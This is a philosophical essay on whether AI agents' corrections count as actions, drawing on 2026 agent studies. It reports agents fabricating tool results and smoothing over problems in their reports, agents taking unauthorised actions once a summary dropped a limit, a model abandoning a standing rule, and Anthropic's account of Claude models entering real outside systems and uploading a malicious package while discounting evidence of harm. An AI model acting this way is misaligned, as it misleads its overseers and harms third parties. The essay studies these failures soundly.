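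Agents did worse in the more realistic tests of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026). They recovered correctly in 19 to 68% of the runs with faults, and in 6 to 26% they confidently reported a result they had never obtained. Agents mostly admitted failure when a tool refused access outright, but they invented results in up to 38% of runs when it returned only part of the data. They usually went wrong when they first accepted the faulty data, before retrying anything. The feedback loop was closed in these runs, but nothing the agents read prompted them to correct the mistake.

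### A call that cannot be undone

Suppose the owner also wants the agent to email the new delivery dates to 10,000 customers. Nobody can recall the emails once they are sent, so sending them is a ballistic action, like releasing a dart. The tool responds within seconds, but the agent can use the response only to decide what to do next, such as whether to send an apology. It has to guide the action beforehand, perhaps by emailing the owner a sample and waiting for a reply.

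With a call like this, trying to correct an error can make things worse. Suppose the tool sends all the emails but times out before confirming it. If the agent then calls the tool again, every customer gets the email twice. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) warns of this risk when an agent blindly retries a tool that changes something. After a timeout, the agents in Kraishan's study called the same tool at least three times in a row in 21.4% of trials, though seldom with exactly the same inputs. A timeout shows only that no reply arrived, so an agent that is in control would check whether the emails went out before sending them again.

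### From noticing to doing

An agent can receive accurate feedback and still not act on it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents on online services that returned well-formed but wrong data. Even after a warning, 70.1% of the agents' answers were wrong. When a short instruction also allowed them to answer "cannot be determined", this fell to 18.2%, although some models were still wrong in up to 59% of cases. The instruction had no effect when the agents had no evidence of a fault. So the agents could use the warning, but many of them apparently assumed they had to give a number.

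*Aegis* (2025) found something similar in agents that used GPT-4.1. The agent already had the information it needed in 75% of the failures on airline tasks and 88% of those on retail tasks. The researchers attribute these failures to distraction by the rest of the model's input, because the model could perform a failed step when they gave it that step alone.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied the problem in a task where they knew the best move at every step. The open model gpt-oss-20b moved around a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing and chose a direction. The researchers separately asked it about the grid, for example whether there was a wall to its left. In three of their examples, the model walked into a wall although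 it had correctly answered that the way was blocked.

To see whether better information led to better choices, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. At the points where they also asked it six questions about the grid, its preferred move changed 682 times. The correctness of at least one answer also changed in only 14 of these cases (2.1%). The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of these cases.

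The written reasoning influenced the choice much more than changes to the model's internal activity did. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the right one, the model always switched to it if it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%. It switched in 62.5% of cases if that probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. Adding a pattern for a particular move to the model's internal activity produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random pattern did.

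These results suggest that a model can register information without responding to it, and Bishop requires both. But they come from one small model in one puzzle. The questions were also asked in separate runs, so the model may have worked out that the way was blocked only because it was asked. Reasoning before choosing made the model's moves more consistent with the information in its internal states. If this carries over to coding, it helps our agent to write down that the holiday list covers only the current year, because written reasoning influences its next step most.

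An agent may also notice an obstacle and not tell the user. In Kraishan's study, some agents that carried a wrong value forward also smoothed over the inconsistency in their reports to the user. The reports don't show whether the agents had noticed the problem, but the agents didn't tell the user, who could have acted on it.

### The model, the software and the user

If the shop's owner watches every step and can stop the agent, she is ready and able to intervene. By the standard Frankfurt applied to his driver, she guides the task too, just as the superhero seems to guide Ian's bullet without ever touching it. If she reads only the final report, she can correct only what it mentions. If the agent leaves out an obstacle, such as a missing file, she is less able to guide the task, however willing she is to step in.

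The software around the model can also make corrections. *Same Error, Different Recovery* describes a plugin for Google's agent toolkit that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model advice on what went wrong. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a separate layer that watches for failures such as invalid tool calls and repeated actions. When it detects one, it gives the model lessons from similar failures and then checks whether the agent has recovered. The monitors in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) flag results that break a tool's stated rules and suggest ways to recover, but leave the choice to the agent.

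Ruben's helper uses feedback only to keep the patient's nerve connected, and software that repeats a call after a dropped connection does the same for the model. Sentry's lessons also influence what the model does next, so the recovery is partly Sentry's doing. A guard that blocks doubtful answers makes the correction itself, so a drop in wrong answers is not evidence that the model guides its own answers. In the study of wrong data from online services, a guard called SilentGuard answered 67% of tasks when a quarter of them had faults, and 3.3% of its answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% with no guard.

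A tester can find out whether the model or the extra layer makes a correction by removing the layer and seeing whether the correction still happens. In our trace, the test runner reports only which tests failed. Nothing in the software links the failures to the holiday list, so that correction comes from the model.

Bishop's clause about feedback to another person gives no reason to count the guidance as the developers'. The developers of our agent didn't decide how to fix the shop's function, and they receive no feedback about the shop. They did influence the agent. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, argue that developers determine how far a system behaves as if it had intentions when they decide how much it remembers, how far ahead it plans and how freely it uses tools. This influence is much like that of Plum's neuroscientists, who influenced him before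 he began to deliberate, except that the developers had no particular edit in mind.

### A thermostat corrects itself too

Few people think a thermostat acts when it turns the heating back on. If the coding agent only does what a thermostat does, in more steps, then its corrections are no better evidence of action than the thermostat's. Frankfurt's definition of purposive behaviour is especially open to this objection, since a thermostat seems to satisfy it, as does a pupil that widens in the dark.

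One reply is that agency comes in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues rank humans above fish and fish above thermostats, and regard adaptation as the most important feature of an agent. In their example, Mr Jones waters his grass because watering makes it green, and he might water less if somebody replaced it with a kind that needed less water. A thermostat, by contrast, would keep switching its heater on in a cold room even if somebody had replaced the heater with a cooler. Kraishan's agents did adapt when a tool's input was renamed. They ended in the expected state 59.2% of the time, close to the 63.3% for runs without a fault.

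Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, replace the single scale with seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of them. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room has more, and so does a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle, and Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that these are agents of a limited kind. Applied to our two examples, the list gives roughly this result:

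| Capacity | Thermostat | Coding agent in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Representing its surroundings, itself and its options | Temperature only | Files, test results and available tools |
| Having goals | A temperature that somebody set | A working function, which the owner asked for |
| Estimating how good each option is | None | Probably some, since it chooses a likely fix |
| Making decisions | On or off, by a fixed rule | Chooses among many possible edits |
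| Planning and monitoring itself | None | Edits, tests and revises |
| Learning from feedback | None | Within the task, through the text it has read |
| Working without outside control | Yes, within its one task | Yes, between the owner's messages |

The two differ on nearly every row. But the table doesn't show how much of each capacity a system needs before its corrections count as its own. The anarchic hand, for instance, makes complex movements that don't belong to the patient. Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, which mainly choose their own sub-goals and plans.

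### Must an agent's standards be its own?

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, think that language models fall short however well they perform. They set three conditions for being an agent and illustrate them with a bacterium that swims towards sugar:

- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least maintains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings. The bacterium builds its own membrane, whereas a language model depends on people and machines to keep it running.
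- **Normativity.** Some things are good or bad for the system because of what it needs to continue. Sugar feeds the bacterium and poisons harm it. A language model gets its standards from its training and has nothing to lose.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings. A language model mostly responds to prompts, though Barandiaran and Almendros grant that reading its own output and using agent software bring it closer to meeting this condition.

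This account explains why a spider acts and a thermostat doesn't, which Frankfurt's definition can't do. Its claim that language models never realise their mistakes without a prompt is weaker, since reasoning models often correct themselves partway through an answer. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that a model's standard for what counts as a mistake still comes from outside, and in our trace the tests did come from the shop. But a human programmer would have worked to the same tests. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that a person takes on such standards as part of an identity that she maintains through her habits and projects, and that the model has no such identity. The disagreement is therefore about whether something's corrections can be actions only if its standards are rooted in its own survival or identity. If so, the trace contains no actions, however closely it fits the conditions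 of Frankfurt, Mele and Bishop.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that language models can't be morally responsible. Responsibility requires an agent to commit itself to what it does, and Keshet holds that such commitment requires mental states that have meaning for the agent itself. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives a wrong reading is faulty rather than mistaken. For Keshet, a language model's output also gets its meaning from people, and picking tokens partly at random makes the output less predictable but doesn't make it a choice. The same applies to a model's written reasoning, since the same process produces it.

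A spider isn't morally responsible either, but it still acts, so Keshet's conclusion leaves open whether the coding agent acts. The premise about meaning is a bigger problem for Mele's and Bishop's conditions, because they require an intention. If the model's states are about the holiday list only because people interpret them that way, the model has no intention of its own to fix the function.

Keshet supports this premise partly by describing training as a process in which a model learns to predict human text and never learns from its own samples. But Barandiaran and Almendros describe later stages, now common, in which a model generates its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Test results also depend on what a program does, not on what people tend to write. Keshet could reply that the results still reach the model only as more tokens. But a person's brain also receives only nerve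 impulses, so the form in which information arrives can't settle the matter by itself.

List (2025) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that having mechanical parts can't rule out agency, since humans consist of cells that have no minds. On List's view, a system controls its actions if its intentional states, such as goals and beliefs, make the difference to what it does, and we should credit it with such states if doing so explains its behaviour well. A goal and a belief explain the agent's second edit well. The agent was trying to get the delivery dates right, and it had learned that the list ended in December. If the goal or the belief had been different, it would probably have made a different edit. Giving a thermostat goals adds nothing, because we can explain everything it does by describing its switch.

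### Ward's test for intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for whether an agent intends an outcome. Roughly, it does if it would no longer have reason to prefer its action if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

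Researchers can apply the test using only a system's behaviour. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, it told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it told him to chew the aspirin. Ward and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him an ambulance.

We can use the test to find out what our coding agent was aiming at. Suppose the owner tells it that a colleague has already arranged for all 40 tests to pass, but that the function is unchanged. If the agent leaves the function alone, it was making its edits to pass the tests. If it still corrects the December dates, it had a further aim. An agent may also have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, so Ward and colleagues allow for sets of outcomes. If the agent cared about both the tests and the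 delivery dates, guaranteeing only one might not change what it did.

The test can mislead because changing the prompt may change more than the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but the extra sentence may have just made the request look more dangerous.

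A thermostat also passes the test, because it leaves the heating off if somebody lights a fire that keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues admit that their behavioural definition covers "a very broad range of systems", and say that the definition suits a system better the more that system behaves like a rational agent.

The test is also less useful for deviant causal chains. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. They say Louis didn't intend this because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. But if he had recognised his uncle, and the sight had made him lose control of the car, he still wouldn't have killed him intentionally. The definition identifies what a decision was for, but Louis never decided to swerve. It applies to the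 agent's second edit only if we already count the edit as something the agent decided to do.

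## An agent on a long task: whether one intention lasts

The coding agent repaired the delivery function in five steps. Suppose the shop's owner now asks it to move ten years of orders to a new database, and not to delete anything from the old one until she has checked the copy. The job takes six hours and several hundred tool calls. On Mele's account, an intention must sustain an action until the action is complete, so an intention that started the copying in the first hour would still have to be sustaining it in the sixth.

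### What the next step receives

At each step, the software runs the model again on the text so far. A model's internal state at any token depends only on the tokens up to that point, so this recreates essentially the same states, including any plan they held for the third hour of the task. As long as the text comes back complete, the gap between two tool calls matters little more than the gap between two tokens.

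The text doesn't always come back complete. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, treats a series of tool calls as one turn and requires developers to send the model's reasoning back with each tool result. But Anthropic's *Context windows* describes removing the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model no longer sees it. On some newer models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, developers who edit the earlier conversation can choose to drop the affected reasoning and let the model continue without it. Our agent might then see that it copied the 2019 orders first, but not why.

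A model can also take in only a limited amount of text, its context window. When a job outgrows the window, the agent summarises its history or selects part of it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) calls this context compaction, and notes that the agent then works from the shortened version instead of the full history. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long jobs, and says that agent software often triggers it well before the window is full. Some projects also run over several sessions, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before".

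| Where the break comes | What the model receives next | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Between two tool calls | The text so far, normally with the reasoning | Little or nothing |
| After a new message from the user | The earlier messages, tool calls and results | Earlier reasoning, in some systems |
| After compaction | A summary, sometimes with the latest steps word for word | Whatever the summary left out |
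| At the start of a new session | Files and notes | The whole conversation |

### Sustained or replaced

Aguilar asked Bishop whether the intention that starts an action also carries it through. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* finds it more plausible that one intention continues throughout, but adds that we still need an explanation of what makes a later state count as "the same" intention.

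A person's intention can last without one uninterrupted process. A woman who spends a year writing a novel doesn't acquire a new intention to finish it every morning, presumably because something in her brain preserves the intention while she sleeps. If an agent's intention required an uninterrupted process, it wouldn't last a minute, because the model computes nothing while it waits for a tool. But the written record might preserve the agent's intention during those gaps.

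A more reasonable standard is that a later intention continues an earlier one if it has the same content and has it because the earlier one did. Matching content isn't enough. If the owner's business partner, who knows nothing of her request, asks for the same job in a separate session, the two sessions involve separate intentions with the same content. In the original session, the goal at step 300 matches the goal at step 1 because the record has carried it forward. By this standard, the intention lasts as long as the record preserves its content and that content still affects what the agent does.

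This means the intention can last only as long as the record does. It also means that finding the goal in the text doesn't show that the intention has lasted, since the agent might be ignoring it.

### Picking up from notes

A programmer who loses her train of thought during a phone call may recover it from a note on her desk: "2017 orders next, then check the totals". Few people would say that she has abandoned one intention and formed another. She wrote the note because she intended to do these things, and the note helps her keep intending them.

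The agent is like her in this respect, since what it reads includes its own earlier outputs. It is better off in one way, because a complete transcript restores far more of its earlier state than a short note could restore of hers.

The comparison fails in two other ways. The programmer still remembers why the job matters, and would probably be suspicious if somebody had changed the note to "delete the 2017 orders". The agent has its general training but no separate memory of this job to check the record against. It also depends on its record at every step, while she uses notes to recover from an interruption.

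Osmani's *Long-running Agents* quotes another comparison from Anthropic, of a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of what happened before. If the night engineer finishes what the day engineer began, the project has continued, but two people have had two intentions. Using the same model on every shift isn't enough to make two steps part of one agent's action, because that model may also be working for thousands of other customers at the same moment. Developers can also switch models partway through a job. When researchers did this, the new model's behaviour often depended on what the old one had left in the record.

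### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. Their agents managed a fictional fund's investments with instructions to pursue one goal, such as minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Each step was a quarter of a year, in which the agent received a budget and could look up emissions and buy or sell stocks. The high-emission companies grew much faster than the others, so no agent could pursue both low emissions and high profits.

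The researchers then applied pressure. If the goal was low emissions, the agent might read an email from a pension fund that was missing its targets, or an article about a rival that had dropped its environmental policy. None of the messages told it to change its goal. The main drift score was the drop in the share of available money that the agent put into the right stocks, compared with a run without pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score was 0.2.

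When the goal was stated plainly, the four models scored between 0.25 and 0.37 after 30 quarters if the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was profit. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

In a harder version, the agent had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. Nobody told it when to switch. The first phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases, though it sometimes failed to sell all the high-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters.

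Across the models, agents drifted more through what they failed to sell than through what they bought. An agent that holds the wrong stocks can drift by doing nothing, much as a coasting driver can leave the road by not steering. The goal prevents this only if it leads the agent to change something that would otherwise stay the same.

The goal's distance back in the text does not seem to explain most of the drift. When a single message of the same length, repeating one token, replaced the first phase, most of the drift disappeared. In a second test, the messages to the agent stayed the same but meaningless strings replaced its replies. Drift tended to increase with the number of replaced replies, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The evidence for this is weaker, since most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically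 significant. If this explanation is right, the goal keeps its strength but competes with something like a habit.

### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When given the stronger instructions, they showed almost no drift from the profit goal over 30 steps.

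Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The original instructions were still in the text, so these two could treat the earlier purchases as mistakes, while the others followed them at least in part.

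Another of their experiments tests what sustains the behaviour. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to demand low emissions and left the rest of the record unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the reasoning version of Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on pursuing profit. The written goal was sustaining the behaviour in the models that switched, while the record of past behaviour seems to have been enough to sustain it in the other two. If a person ignored a forged change to her notes, that would show that her intention didn't depend on them. This is less likely to explain why the two models kept pursuing profit, since they had no memory outside the record.

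The results depend on the setting. When the task was to order patients in a hospital queue by whether they had insurance, most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift. Each trading experiment had only ten runs, and each hospital experiment only five. The handover results may not apply to the strongest current models, which are well ahead of all those tested.

### Losing the goal and pursuing it badly

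An agent can fail at a long task because it loses its intention, or because it keeps the intention but guides its work badly. Suppose that after four hours our agent treats the job as freeing disk space and efficiently deletes the old orders. It is guiding its work well, but it has lost its original intention. Suppose instead that it still aims to copy every order but skips 2017 without noticing. It has kept its intention and is still doing what it set out to do, but it is monitoring its work poorly.

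One way to tell them apart is to remind the agent of the goal. A reminder should correct the first agent but do little for the second, which needs to know about the missing year.

Asking the agent what it is trying to do can also help. When Arike and colleagues did this at the end of their hardest runs, GPT-4o mini usually stated a goal at odds with its instructions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did, which matches how far each had drifted. But a model might infer its goal from what it has just done, so its answer is weaker evidence than the effect of a reminder.

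Menon and colleagues found several models that seemed to have kept the goal but pursued it badly. After a handover, the reasoning versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash typically identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. In the runs with a temporary goal, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. Some of this may have been a misunderstanding, because GPT-5-mini went from struggling to succeeding consistently when the instructions said explicitly that existing holdings counted as part of the budget. Before that, it may have intended to invest new money well, in which case it had been carrying out its intention properly.

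An agent's intention can also change during a task. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), coding agents received 12 requests in a row and a standing rule. In one test the rule was to save time by reusing an earlier security check, while comments in the code gave arguments for checking again. GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth request. A second model, which looked for explicitly planned violations, found the same trend. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, GPT-5 mini hardly drifted.

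GPT-5 mini seems to have given the rule up for a reason. It had not forgotten the rule, or tried and failed to follow it. Giving up an intention for a reason is different from the intention failing to last. The owner may still be right to object, since the decision was hers to make. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators have no standard criterion for goal drift, and that distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation is an open problem.

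Finally, an agent may still have the goal in its text and simply stop too early. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would end tasks prematurely as it neared the limit of its context window. The company's engineers changed the software to restart the model with a new context. The goal had stayed in the text after it stopped influencing what the model did, and Mele's condition requires that influence.

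### Summaries that keep the goal and drop its limits

The owner asked for a copy of the orders and no deletions. The summary "copied 2015 to 2020, four years left, disk nearly full" is accurate and useful, but it omits the instruction not to delete anything.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, looked for omissions of this kind in long tasks. In one, agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules. They could not copy the original, use the internet, or submit work derived from the original. The instructions for writing summaries asked explicitly for constraints that should persist. Even so, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the one before, so a lost rule usually stayed lost. Models differed greatly:

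| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of three |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 |

The goal itself lasted much better. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted their history early and often or late and rarely, and GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the agents' files, which an agent can reread to find out what it has built and what remains. But the files don't show what it must not do. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries omitted 6.2% of users' requirements about what to build, 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone.

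Losing a rule doesn't always lead to breaking it. Agents that cheated in the rebuilding task had started before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect directly in *The Missing Boundary* by controlling what the summary contained. In one simulated task, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a live system and wait for the release owner's approval. When the summary kept the goal but omitted the need for approval, the agent restored the old version without permission in all 25 runs. Across this and three similar tasks, agents took an unauthorised action in 87% of runs when the summary left out the limits, and in none of 100 runs when it kept them.

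Shortening the history did no harm when the limits stayed in it, which is a more useful result than the unsurprising one that agents break limits nobody has told them about. In a broader set of tests, agents whose limits were intact still crossed them in about 9% of the runs that offered an opportunity, so keeping a rule in the record doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it.

If, as Mele holds, the content of an intention is a plan, then dropping a limit from the plan changes the intention. "Copy the orders" and "copy the orders and delete nothing" are different plans. An agent that deletes the old database in its fifth hour to make room for the last four years of orders may be guiding its work well by its current intention, but that intention is only part of the one it started with.

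### Can a written record hold an agent together?

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, think the problem goes deeper than bad summaries. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent must remain identifiable as the same agent over time, at least for as long as it is acting.
2. A language model keeps no record of its own from one call to the next.
3. Supplying the earlier text makes the system look continuous. But this continuity comes from how somebody selects, shortens and arranges the text, and not from the model.
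4. Random choices of token and small changes of wording can also lead to very different behaviour.
5. So agents built on language models don't reliably meet a precondition of agency.

The best reply is that the argument draws a conclusion about the agent from a claim about the model. The agent is the model together with its software and its record, and this larger system does keep track of what has happened. Perrier and Bennett themselves say that corporations, which have no bodies, get their identity from stable institutional practices such as the law. A company can carry out a contract even if every member of the board that signed it has been replaced, because the new members work from minutes and contracts. If written records can help hold a company together, it is hard to see why they could never do so for a software agent.

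The fourth step also matters less for a single task than it may seem. Two runs from the same starting point can turn out differently even if each is continuous. Perrier and Bennett distinguish continuity within one run from persistence across several, and our agent needs only continuity to finish copying the orders.

They can answer that a company's practices are stable because laws and auditors protect its records, whereas a program may cut an agent's record at any point. The summaries that lost nearly all the rules support this answer. But the summaries by Opus 4.6 kept most of the rules, so how much continuity an agent has depends on the system. That supports Perrier and Bennett's practical proposal to measure these properties before, during and after an agent's use more than it supports a general verdict that such agents lack them.

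If the record is part of the agent, it matters who writes it. When Salle and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write GPT-5.4's summaries, GPT-5.4's score on a test of reproducing research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43. Suppose the owner's business partner secretly edits the summary to include an instruction to delete the old database. The agent deletes it, checks that it has gone and reports success. The intention behind the deletion came from the edit and replaced the original intention. Feedback still returns to the agent, so Bishop's clause about feedback doesn't exclude the deletion. Buckareff, who denies that Plum acts when neuroscientists fix his decision, might well say that the partner deleted the database. If the partner had asked openly, the agent could have replied that the owner hadn't checked the copy yet.

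## Models that took real systems for simulated ones: feedback received and discounted

The agent that deleted the old database had no sign that its instructions were forged. In four security tests, Claude models also worked from a false premise, but they kept receiving evidence against it.

### What the models were told

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes incidents involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. Each model was playing capture the flag, an exercise in which the player breaks into a fictional organisation's computers to find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. It did not tell them which systems belonged to the exercise. The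 runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and in each incident the model entered a real outside system.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and later entered a real security company's database. At action 81 it wrote that the repository's defence against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it wrote that uploading to the real repository would be a real-world attack and not okay, and then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted characters.

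Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5 to find out whether the model could have read the evidence correctly. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so at only three points, about 1% of its actions.

The research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a sealed replica. In its reasoning, the model counted 31% of the evidence from this period as signs of a real system, while a separate copy of the model counted 66% of it. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

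Opus 4.7 found a company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and wrote that the company's website was real, but wrongly assumed the site was part of the exercise. When researchers later paused copies of the run and asked whether it had permission to enter, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had given permission, it always admitted it had none.

### From operational failure to misalignment

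In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). Anthropic reasoned that its models had believed they were in a simulation because it had told them so.

By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, because they read the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and for recklessness, because they tended to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

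### The locksmith at the wrong door

Suppose a burglar tells a locksmith that she has locked herself out of flat 4, which belongs to someone else. He picks the lock skilfully, adjusting his tool whenever a pin sticks.

The locksmith controls every movement, and his hands do what he intends. His mistake comes from a false belief that he had good reason to hold. The case would be deviant if he realised whose door it was, intended to open it anyway, and was so frightened by this that his hands jerked and sprang the lock.

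Now suppose he sees a stranger's name on the bell and a stranger's photographs through the letterbox. He thinks the woman has probably just moved in, and carries on. He still controls his hands and may still believe her, but he is being reckless. Lawyers usually call someone reckless if he is aware of a risk and takes it anyway, and negligent if he should have noticed the risk but didn't. Both faults presuppose control, since a man isn't reckless for what his hands do in a spasm.

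The Claude incidents don't look like deviance, because the models' tool calls did what their reasoning had set out to do. At least for Mythos 5, the September evidence makes it hard to accept the July account's view that the incidents were mainly mistakes. When Anthropic paused copies of the run shortly after the model committed to the upload, up to 88% of the copies' answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. By action 250, only about 15% did. The model seems to have been aware of the risk when it made its plan and to have lost sight of it while carrying the plan out.

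One paused copy of Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. The researchers pointed out that it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. It lowered its estimate to 1 or 2%, when it should have checked whether the target was real. Across all such exchanges, Mythos 5 withdrew its admission of possible harm in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

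### Guided under which description?

Davidson held that one event can have many descriptions, so the locksmith's act is intentional as "opening the door of flat 4" and unintentional as "letting a burglar in". Similarly, a model's break-in could be intentional as an attempt to complete the exercise and unintentional as breaking into a company. Davidson counts an event as an action if it is intentional under at least one description, so if the models have intentions at all, breaking into the companies was something they did.

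The entry was intentional under different descriptions for different models. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real, so it intended to enter a real company's system, but it seems not to have intended to enter without permission. Whether Mythos 5 also intended to enter a real system depends on whether it really took the internet for a simulation. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told that its reply was a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for reading its internal activity also detected a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where it described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this signal as weak evidence, because these tools can produce made-up explanations.

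It is more useful to ask what the models would have corrected. What counts as a correction depends on the goal, so a process may be guided under one description and not under another. The models' actions were clearly guided under the description "trying to find the flag". Mythos 5 spent hundreds of actions getting an account with the repository. When one approach failed it tried another, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic tested other descriptions by editing what the models had just read at points in the original record and rerunning them from there.

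| Model | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the systems were real | Said far more often that they might be real (88%, up from 11%), but went ahead about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
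| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | Acted on the company's system in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Acted on it in 23% of reruns, nearly always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never acted on it |

Opus 4.7 was therefore guided, to a fair extent, under the description "attacking only what I am allowed to attack". It would stop when it learned that it lacked permission, but it made no effort to find out whether it had permission. Mythos 5 was guided under "attacking only simulated systems" in a much weaker sense, because it corrected itself only when it could no longer doubt that the systems were real. The reruns were short and began with the model's earlier conduct already in the record, so the percentages are less reliable than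 the differences between them.

The first row is also evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 went ahead *because* it thought the internet was simulated. If that belief had been its reason, weakening the belief should have made it hesitate more often. If it went ahead because it still thought a simulation more likely, then its reason was that the attack was probably harmless, which is also the reckless locksmith's reason.

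### Progress and premises

The locksmith can tell from the movement of the pins how the job is going, and from the name on the bell whether he should be doing it. Feedback about a task's progress shows whether the last step worked, while feedback about its premises shows whether the task is what the agent took it to be.

A single tool result can give a language model both feedback on its progress and evidence about whether its premise is true. The repository's defence against automated sign-ups was an obstacle on the way to the flag, and it was also evidence that the repository was real. Mythos 5 took several hundred actions to deal with the obstacle and two to deal with the evidence. Anthropic found five places where the model's reasoning responded to evidence that the system was real by noting that the next step would work either way. None of these steps was harmful in itself, but the remark,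 though correct about progress, did not address whether the system was simulated.

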